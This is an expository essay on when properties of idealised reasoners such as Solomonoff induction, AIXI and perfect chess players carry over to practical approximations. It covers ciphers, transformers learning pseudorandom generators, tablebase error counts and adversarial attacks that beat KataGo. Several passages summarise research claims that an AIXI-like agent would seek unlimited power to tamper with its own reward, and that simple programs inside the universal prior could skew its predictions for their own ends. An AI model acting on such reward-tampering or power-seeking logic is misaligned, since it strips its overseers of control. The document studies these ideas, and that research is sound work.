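# When do the properties of an idealised reasoner carry over to practical approximations of it?

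## What an idealised reasoner is, and what it means for a property to carry over

An idealised reasoner is a complete specification of how to form beliefs or choose actions that ignores limits of time, memory or computability. One example is a chess player who follows every possible line to the end of the game before moving. Another is a gambler whose betting odds on all the propositions of mathematics never contradict one another. Nobody can build either, so engineers build approximations instead. An approximation is a reasoner that a machine could run, at least in principle, and that someone intends or believes to behave like the ideal.

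Theorists like idealised reasoners because they can prove things about them. Theorems about practical programs are rare, because these programs are full of shortcuts and incidental engineering details. A theorist who has proved that an ideal has some property usually wants to draw conclusions about real machines too. This requires the property to carry over, which means that the approximation also has it, either exactly or to a stated degree. Some properties carry over and others fail completely, and it is hard to tell in advance which will.

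### From program length to AIXI

Many of the ideals in this debate come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds the four main definitions one from another.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write ℓ(p) for the length of a program p. Then

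K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A different choice of U changes K by at most a constant. No program computes K exactly. One can find shorter and shorter programs for x, but in general one cannot tell whether the shortest has been found.

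The universal prior turns program length into probability. Feed U a stream of fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the coin spells out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ), which halves with each extra bit. The prior probability that the data begin with the string x is then

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who defined this prior in the 1960s, is Bayesian prediction from it. After the data x, the probability that the next symbol is a comes to

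ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x)

In effect, every program whose output contradicts the data is dropped, and the predictions of the rest are combined using their original weights. If only two programs remained, one of 10 bits and one of 13, their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. If they disagreed about the next bit, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program's prediction. In reality, infinitely many programs remain, and no general method can tell which of them will ever print another symbol, so no machine can do the calculation exactly. Solomonoff proved that the exact calculation would predict well. If the data are bits from any computable probability distribution, the expected squared errors of all the predictions, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of that distribution, plus a constant.

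AIXI is Hutter's extension of this from predicting to acting. The agent outputs an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats. Its next action is the one recommended by whichever policy p (a rule that gives an action for every history) maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

Here q ranges over all environment programs that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far, given its actions, and V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q from now up to a chosen horizon. AIXI evaluates every policy in each of these environments, averages the results with more weight on simpler environments, takes one step, and starts again.

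By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the prior depends on U. For prediction, the choice of U changes the bounds only by a constant, but nobody knows of a comparable theorem for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes unlucky or adversarial choices of U that make AIXI "misbehave drastically". It also shows that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI is therefore a family of ideal agents, one for each U, and a property that holds for one can fail for another even before any approximation is made.

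### Why study a machine that nobody can build

Hutter's own reason for studying an idealised reasoner is that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has said precisely what solving those problems would mean. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of what it would mean.

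Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers want), turned this into a method called unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave if it had far more computing power than could exist. The main argument for it is that an unlimited computer can run any program that a limited one can, so anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. Being unable to write down even the unlimited program suggests confusion about the problem, which faster hardware won't fix. Having the unlimited program does not guarantee that a practical one will soon follow. Claude Shannon described perfect chess by exhaustive search in 1950, but a machine did not beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, compares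 the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary mechanics, which cannot be made but which students need to understand before they can deal with lumpy objects on rough slopes.

Some unbounded solutions are uninformative, though, because they use unlimited computing power to bypass the part of the problem we want to understand. For example, an agent with unlimited computing power could decide whether to trust a successor it has designed by simulating it exactly and seeing what it does. This requires the agent to be larger than the successor, but we want to know how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

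Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) make a bolder argument for ideals in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. "Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's term for the study of devices that known physical law permits but nobody yet has the tools to make. For example, Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that the laws of physics allow the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area than that. Muehlhauser and Hibbard hope to gain similar foresight about AI by studying the mathematical structure of broad classes of agents, such as all those that maximise a reward from their environment. They concede that some experts see no productive path from AIXI to human-level AI, but they value AIXI as the first model of general intelligent behaviour specified completely enough to support formal arguments.

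The analogy is imperfect, as they recognise, because Feynman's pin was physically possible and AIXI never will be. So they exclude AIXI itself and base their case on finite variants, adding that the results they review "don't depend on the assumption of infinite computation". That may well be right, but a finite agent can still be far too large for any computer, and they don't show that the results carry over from such an agent to one that could be built.

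These two arguments are easily confused, but they have different requirements. The inference at the core of unbounded analysis runs only from failure in the unlimited case to failure in the limited one, so no property has to carry over. Exploratory engineering uses the unlimited case to predict what limited agents will do, and those predictions are reliable only to the extent that the relevant properties carry over.

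### What people usually assume

People who make such predictions tend to divide an ideal reasoner's properties into two kinds. Purpose-level properties, such as seeking reward, follow from what the reasoner is trying to achieve. Brute-force capabilities, such as breaking any code by trying every key, exist only because the ideal reasoner can search without limit. The common view is that only the purpose-level properties carry over.

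The two halves of this view tend to appear separately. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) rely on the half about purposes. They review arguments that an agent like AIXI would seek power without limit in order to intervene in the provision of its own reward, and they connect this with real machines by remarking that "undiscovered tractable approximations are likely feasible". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that Hutter co-authored, supports the half about brute force. It lists the limits of practical computation among the constraints on any superintelligence. But it also complicates the division between the two halves by noting that these limits often concern the worst case and that approximate solutions often do far better in practice, so an approximation may get much of the benefit of brute force without using it.

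A property that comes from an agent's purpose can also depend on its capabilities, and the common view doesn't specify how much capability is enough. For example, an agent that maximises reward will interfere with the source of its reward only if it can represent that source and work out that interfering would increase its reward. AIXI can do this because its hypotheses include every computable world. A small agent with the same purpose may have no hypothesis that includes this option.

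Nobody has supplied a rigorous test to settle such cases. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) discusses the worry that some of the simple programs favoured by the universal prior contain agents who would skew its predictions for their own ends. Wyeth notes that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument "may or may not apply". A participant in another discussion of this worry, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that leaving out running time is part of idealising. The participant suggests that if all real predictors turned out to favour fast computations, theorists could add that bias to the ideal and redo the argument. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing what all real predictors have in common. In the series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth asks for a more systematic approach,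 in which the limitations people informally attribute to AIXI as a model of bounded agents would become theorems within AIXI's own mathematics.

### Close in score, in behaviour or in workings

"Approximates" has at least three meanings. An approximation can be near-optimal, meaning that its score is within a stated margin of the best possible. It can behave like the ideal, taking the same actions in the same circumstances. Or it can work like the ideal internally, reaching its decisions by similar steps from similar beliefs.

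Suppose a courier must deliver a parcel to a house across a lake, and scores 100 points minus one for each minute lost against the fastest route. One plan, which scores 100, is to leave by the north gate, take the ridge road, cross the toll bridge and deliver at the front door. Another, which scores 99, is to leave by the south gate, take the marsh road, board the ferry and deliver at the back door. The plans have no step in common. A theorist who proved that the ideal courier crosses the bridge would therefore be wrong to expect the same of every courier who scores within a point of the ideal, but could safely predict that the parcel arrives.

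The two predictions differ because a near-best score ensures a behaviour when going without it would lose many points, but need not otherwise. Suppose that every plan that avoids the bridge loses at least g points, and that a courier's average score is within ε points of the best. Then the courier avoids the bridge on at most a fraction ε/g of trips, since otherwise the average would be lower. If the ferry is only a minute slower, g is 1, and with a margin of one point the bound doesn't limit how often the courier avoids the bridge. If the ferry were twenty minutes slower, the courier would take the bridge on at least nineteen trips in twenty with the same margin.

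Two reasoners can also behave the same way while working differently. For example, one courier compares all the routes every morning and always picks the bridge, while another follows a card that reads "north gate, ridge road, bridge". An observer could watch them for a year and see no difference until the bridge closes. If two policies agreed on every possible history, their workings would make no difference to what they did. But nobody observes every possible history, so predicting what a reasoner will do in the unobserved ones requires knowing something about how it works.

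Accurate beliefs do not guarantee good results either. Hutter proves that AIXI's beliefs converge on the true environment, but warns that this is not enough to show that its behaviour converges on that of an agent who knew the environment from the start. He gives an example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 brings reward for ever and action 1 brings none, and in the other the effects are swapped. Any first action therefore forfeits all reward in one of the two worlds, even if the agent later learns exactly which world it is in.

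### Approximations by design and by description

Some approximations are made by starting from the ideal and removing what cannot run. Examples are AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of programs, and MC-AIXI, which uses a small class of models and random sampling and can play Pac-Man. The designer can list what was removed and sometimes also say which properties remain. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests running Solomonoff induction only over programs up to a certain length and running time. This is computable, and the commenter says it keeps a weaker form of the ideal's guarantee, in which its extra errors relative to any predictor within the same limits are at most that predictor's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Another participant objected that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating physics is so slow, and that the winning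 programs would then not be what we mean by scientific theories. The first replied that most working science consists of approximations that need little computation anyway. I don't think the objection contradicts the guarantee, which limits prediction errors but doesn't specify how the winning programs work.

Other systems are described as approximations only after they are built. Genewein and colleagues grant that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare its relation to practice to that of thermodynamics to engine building. But they argue that pretraining, in which a large network learns to predict text from across the internet, can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They treat AIXI as a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is the network's architecture and training procedure together,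 rather than the finished model. They leave open whether today's systems also approximate AIXI's other half, planning. Because a system of this kind was not made by simplifying the ideal in known ways, researchers first have to find out in what sense, and how closely, the system approximates it.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, goes further and argues that it is misleading to call good practical strategies "approximations to" an ideal like Solomonoff's. Any averaging over models that a computer can do happens inside some program, and that program is only one of the hypotheses that Solomonoff induction already weighs. The ideal's added advantage comes from doing the same thing uncomputably, which no practical strategy can do. Averaging over models and penalising complexity may still both be excellent ideas. The objection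 is strongest against approximations by description, which may share no more than a good idea with the ideal. It is weaker against the induction with cut-offs, whose guarantee, if the commenter is right, compares it only with predictors that a computer could run.

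## Breaking codes

Breaking codes is the usual example of a brute-force capability. Solomonoff induction would break almost every cipher in use, because it weighs every possible program, including the one that produced the cipher's output. A program fast enough to be practical cannot do this if some widely believed but unproven cryptographic assumptions are true.

Many ciphers rely on a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string (the seed, or key) into a long stream of bits that looks random. The sender flips each bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1. The receiver, who has the same seed, produces the same stream and flips the bits back. Anyone who can predict the stream can read the message. The generator with its seed filled in is a short program that prints the stream, so it has some weight in the universal prior from the start. That weight is enough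 for the ideal predictor to learn to predict the stream.

### Why the ideal makes few mistakes

Suppose the predictor guesses each bit of the stream before seeing it, using a weighted majority vote. Every program whose output matches the stream so far votes for the bit it would print next, with its usual weight of 2^(−ℓ). Let W be the total weight of the programs that still match. W is at most 1 at the start.

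When the vote is wrong, the programs on the losing side of reality held at least half of the weight cast, and the true bit eliminates all of them. Each mistake therefore cuts W at least in half, so after m mistakes W is at most 2^(−m). The shortest program that prints the true stream survives every round, and its weight is 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the stream. Hence

2^(−K) ≤ W ≤ 2^(−m), and so m ≤ K

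For example, if only the generator's 3-bit seed is secret, the predictor starts with eight candidates with equal votes. The first mistake leaves at most four candidates, the second at most two and the third only one, so the predictor makes at most three mistakes.

For example, a generator with a 1,000-bit program and a 128-bit seed can be written as a single program of about 1,128 bits. The ideal predictor therefore makes at most about 1,128 mistakes, however long the stream is. If the generator's design were built into the predictor, the limit would be 128. Keeping the design secret raises the limit by only about 1,000 mistakes.

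The halving step comes from Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* includes a related theorem about a predictor that guesses each bit at random, using the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns. On a deterministic source, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 0.69 K, plus a constant, which comes to about 780 in the example.

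These bounds assume that the predictor sees the true stream after each guess, like an attacker who already knows part of the message. An unlimited searcher with only the encrypted text could try every key and keep those that produce sensible English. With a few lines of text, only one key would almost always remain.

The one-time pad is an exception. The two parties share a list of truly random bits as long as everything they will ever send, and use each bit once. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, point out that an eavesdropper learns nothing from such a message, however long she computes. The mistake bound doesn't help her because no short program prints the list, so K is about as large as the message. The ideal reasoner therefore breaks ciphers whose keys are much shorter than the traffic they protect. Nearly all practical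 ciphers are like this, because exchanging huge lists of random bits in advance is inconvenient.

### Where the property is lost

Solomonoff induction can keep this property when cut-offs on program length and running time make it computable, so its uncomputability does not explain the loss. A practical generator runs quickly, so with generous cut-offs its program is still among the hypotheses. The derivation then goes through unchanged, and the computable predictor also makes at most about 1,128 mistakes. For any one code, large enough cut-offs are sufficient.

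The difficulty is the amount of computation required. There could be as many as 2^1128 programs to run, a number with 340 digits. An attacker who knows the generator's design needs to try only the seeds, but there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 tries a second, the search takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Doubling the machine's speed offsets only one extra bit of key length.

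A practical predictor would therefore have to succeed without the search, and a secure generator leaves it no way to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. Let G be a function that stretches k bits into n bits. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time (meaning that some fixed power of k limits its number of steps), the difference

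| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

is negligible. Here s is a random seed, u is a string of n truly random bits, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c as k grows. In other words, no fast test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to another condition, that no fast predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin can.

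One direction of this equivalence is easy to check for a stream of a million bits. Suppose a fast predictor guessed at least 505,000 of them correctly for a noticeable share of seeds. We could then build a test that runs the predictor on a string and outputs 1 if at least 505,000 guesses are correct. On truly random bits, every guess has an even chance of being right, so the number of correct guesses averages 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and the chance of reaching 505,000 is below one in 10^21. The test would therefore distinguish the generator from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition. Reversing all the guesses shows that the predictor can't be wrong much more than half the time either. So on almost every seed a fast predictor makes between 495,000 and 505,000 mistakes, whereas the ideal makes at most about 1,128.

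The definition describes only what happens as seeds get longer. To apply it to a 128-bit seed, cryptographers make the more concrete assumption that no feasible computation does noticeably better than guessing.

Predicting the next bit is hard even in the typical case, because the seed in the definition is random. Genewein and colleagues' observation that computational limits often concern only the worst case therefore does not apply here. An attacker who can try only a trillionth of the seeds has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the right one, and otherwise learns almost nothing about the next bit.

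### Limits on learning, and what they assume

A learner that can choose its own experiments need not do better than one that passively predicts a stream, as Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in *How to Construct Random Functions* (journal version 1986). They start with a generator that doubles the length of its input, apply it to a secret string, and cut the result into two halves. The first bit of a chosen input determines which half to keep. The generator then doubles that half, the second bit determines which half of the new result to keep, and so on until the input runs out. With 128-bit inputs, one short secret defines a table of 2^128 entries, any of which takes only 128 steps to compute. A fast algorithm that can look up whichever entries it chooses still cannot tell the table from one filled in by tossing coins.

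Kearns and Valiant extended this kind of result to much simpler rules by treating an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret can decrypt one. Eve can therefore encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes and use each encrypted message, paired with its original, as an example. The rule she is trying to learn, decryption, is simple in the sense that a small circuit can compute it once the owner's secret is built in. Yet if Eve could learn this rule efficiently from her examples, she would have broken the cipher.

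Kearns and Valiant used this to derive limits on learning Boolean formulae, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as simplified neural networks. An algorithm that could learn any of these classes in polynomial time, even slightly better than by guessing, could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem, whatever form it uses to express what it has learned. Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that for several such classes, including formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits, the limits still hold when the learner can choose examples and get their labels.

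All these results depend on unproven assumptions. Goldreich and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Kearns and Valiant assume that particular problems in number theory are hard, such as inverting the RSA function or factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4). A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, the open conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If P = NP instead, a polynomial-time algorithm could recover the seed of any such generator, and code-breaking would carry over to efficient approximations, at least in theory. The claim that it does not carry over is therefore a conjecture, but it has survived decades of attempts to break ciphers.

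### Codes that have a weakness

The limits apply only to codes that are in fact secure. Practical systems break others. In October 2026, for example, TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* described how an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve an 1809 military cipher in six hours.

Weak pseudorandom generators allow a more controlled experiment. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by the rule

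x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c mod m

where "mod m" means keeping the remainder after division by m. If m is a power of two and a and c are well chosen, the sequence runs through all m numbers before repeating. But its lowest binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and the tenth every 1,024. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on such sequences. They then tested them on sequences with values of a and c that had not appeared in training. With m fixed at 2^32, a two-layer model reached 100% accuracy once it had seen enough of a sequence. The amount it needed grew only as about the fourth root of m. When m itself was new to the model, the method worked for values up to 2^16, though less accurately.

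The researchers also examined how a small model did this for m = 2,048. To predict a number, the model looked back by the largest available power of two and copied the low digits, which were the same in both numbers. It worked out the remaining digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where a new digit became available to copy. So the model was exploiting a regularity in the generator and did not need to search through the possible values of a and c.

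Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to permuted congruential generators, which hide this regularity. These generators update a hidden number by the same rule, but output only part of it after shifting and rotating its digits. For m between 2^14 and 2^22, the models passed 90% accuracy after seeing about √m/2 outputs, which is 64 at the smallest m and 1,024 at the largest. The largest experiment used a model with 52 million parameters and about 5.4 billion training tokens. In one test of a simpler generator with m = 2^16, a model that saw only one bit of each number still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

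These transformers are much less efficient than the ideal. At m = 2^22, the unknown a, c and starting number amount to about 63 bits, and each output reveals up to 11. An unlimited searcher who knew the design could therefore identify them from about six outputs, while the transformer needs about a thousand. The gap widens with size. The default generator in NumPy, a standard library for scientific computing, has a 128-bit state, and if the square-root trend continued that far, a transformer would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs. Yet this generator is not secure either, even if a particular learner fails to find its weakness. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack, designed by people, that recovers its state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, given the multiplier and the rest of the design.

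AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks developed by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of them on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years, and the model took 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a hidden symmetry in it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that this cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme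 from the American standardisation process. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the time for recovering such a key as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The other attack is on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, which is equivalent to shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits. SC Media notes that it still requires an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. The full cipher remains unbroken.

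A more recent theoretical advance is far from usable in practice. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released a new method for attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to resist quantum computers, with a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security levels, whereas trying every 128-bit key would take about 2^128. The panel also found no new attack for conventional computers, and human mathematicians had not yet independently checked the proofs.

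People therefore can't neatly sort ciphers beforehand into those that can be broken by insight and those that can be broken only by brute force. HAWK seemed to belong to the second group until the model found the symmetry. Given the usual assumptions, we can safely predict that an efficient approximation won't break every code. To predict that it won't break a particular code, we need confidence that the code has no weakness it could find, and the theory of ideal reasoners can't provide that.

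### Information for an observer with limited time

A million bits from the example generator have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 1,128 bits, but this figure is useless to an observer who cannot find the seed. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computing power. For each model that runs within the observer's time limit, they add the model's length to the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help, and they choose the model with the smallest total. That model's length is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure this observer can learn. The rest of the total is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to this observer.

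For a fast observer, the best model of a secure generator's output is a fair coin, so the output has almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. Measured by time-bounded entropy, a deterministic program has turned 128 random bits into about a million. Neither Kolmogorov's measure nor Shannon's standard one allows such an increase, but practical encryption depends on it.

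A limited observer can also learn things that an unlimited one doesn't need. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited observer can predict the grid by running the rules. An observer without enough computing power for the full simulation does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as shapes that travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. The resulting model can contain more structure than the rules. A theorist who studies only the ideal reasoner may therefore miss some properties of practical ones.

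Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's prediction error falls during training. The estimate therefore depends on what that network managed to find, and can't be used to tell in advance which data are learnable. When Tao and Barkeshli trained a transformer from scratch on a permuted generator with m = 2^20, its error barely fell and its accuracy stuck at 4%. An estimate from that run would have classed the data as almost entirely noise. But a model that had first learned the version with m = 2^18 avoided the long stall and learned to predict the m = 2^20 generator far more accurately.

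## Perfect play in board games

The ideal player of a board game follows every line of play to the end of the game. Its most important property is a guarantee that no opponent can get a better result against it than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play as well as possible. The best practical programs play far better than any human but lack this guarantee. In small board games and simple chess endings, computers can work out the ideal player's moves exactly, so researchers can count how often a strong practical program departs from them.

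### Shannon's two chess programs

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described both the ideal and a practical substitute. Chess games must end, because he counts a game as drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The tree of possible continuations is therefore finite, and one can work backwards from its ends. Let v(P) be +1 if the player to move in position P can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. The rules give the value of a finished game. For every other position,

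v(P) = max over legal moves M of −v(P after M)

with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. The perfect program plays a move that reaches this maximum, so its own moves never reduce its prospects. The opponent's reply can't reduce them either, because v already assumes the best reply. A won position therefore stays won until the game ends, whoever the opponent is. Shannon imagined two such players sitting down to a game. They would survey the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw.

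He also estimated how much computation and storage perfect play would need. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, so a 40-move game gives 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" listing the right move in every position would need about 10^43 entries.

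Shannon's practical program looks only a few moves ahead. It scores the positions it reaches with a formula that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. It then works backwards from these scores as if they were real results. Shannon warned that such rules have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that probably every one of them has counterexamples. The argument for the guarantee fails here, because an error in the scores can make a losing move look best.

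### Chess programs against tablebases

When only a few pieces are left, Shannon's dictionary becomes feasible. Programmers list every position with those pieces, mark the checkmates, work out which positions lead to them by force, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is an endgame tablebase, and public ones cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists whole games, including checkers, that researchers have solved by similar backward analysis. In these cases the guarantee of perfect play carries over exactly.

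In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Programs of this type learn by playing against themselves. A neural network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A tree search then explores lines of play, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have scored well so far. The researchers counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

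They tested 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. The totals below add up their counts for the separate endings.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

Training and search both greatly reduced errors. With 400 simulations (lines tried by the search), the strong network made no mistakes in three-piece positions and erred in about one in 29,000 positions overall. More search usually reduced errors further. In won positions with a king and pawn on each side, the error rate was 0.44% without search, 0.010% with 400 simulations and 0.0015% with 1,600. The rate did not reach zero, even though a tablebase for this ending is tiny by modern standards.

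*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to some five-piece endings and to Stockfish, the other leading chess program. Without search, both programs chose a wrong move in 1% to 2% of positions. In the ending of king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came when the pawn could be captured, a chance that human players seldom miss. Neither program normally plays without search, though, and searching 400 positions removed most of the errors in the endings that the researchers rechecked.

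### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and capture groups by surrounding them. The full game is far too large to solve, so researchers can't count a program's mistakes against perfect play, but they can look for an opponent that beats it. A strategy's exploitability is how much better than the value of the game its most effective opponent can do. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Under rules that exclude draws, a perfect player who takes each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone.

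Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, which gave some theoretical reason to expect strong Go programs to be nearly unexploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether this property carries over to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play.

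The researchers trained an opponent to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, whether or not the opponent played good Go. The opponent started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against the copy. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained opponent would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started with early versions and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

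The first successful opponent exploited a technicality: it got KataGo to pass, ending the game while the scoring rules still favoured the opponent. The researchers blocked this and trained a new opponent, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses one move before the capture.

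This opponent won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the tree search), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The opponent exploits a specific weakness in KataGo but otherwise plays badly, and it loses to human amateurs.

Humans can exploit the blind spot too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

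### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one, they trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge a group's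 safety by a local method that fails on large groups. If so, the transformer should have been less vulnerable.

New attackers beat all three. The table gives their win rates, including one from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate (KataGo's visits per move) |
|---|---|
| December 2023 version, trained on example positions | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
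| May 2024 version, trained on more examples | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) |

All the attacks in the table use rings. The variants look much alike to a human, and beginners can easily learn to defend against them, but the networks' defence against one variant gave little protection against the next. The transformer result counts against the explanation based on convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays its equal may never explore such positions. They also found an unrelated attack in which the December 2023 version needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

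The defences did make attacks require more computation, and each held up well against the attacker it was designed for. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. A program trained this way could still lose to some opponent, but perhaps finding that opponent would take more computation than anybody has available. Cryptographers accept a similar guarantee when they require a code to resist every fast attack, though they have far better evidence that their codes meet it.

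### Positions that come up, and positions that could

Self-play reduces mistakes in the positions that come up during training. Let d(s) be how often position s comes up, and loss(s) the value that the program's move throws away there. Training pushes down the average loss,

Σ d(s) · loss(s)

whereas the guarantee requires loss(s) to be zero in every position that an opponent could bring about. If large rings decided one training game in 100,000, losing all of those games would lower the program's average win rate by only 0.001 percentage points. An opponent who knows about the weakness can aim for a ring in every game. A low average loss limits the damage only while the positions keep coming up at their usual rates, and opponents don't have to respect those rates.

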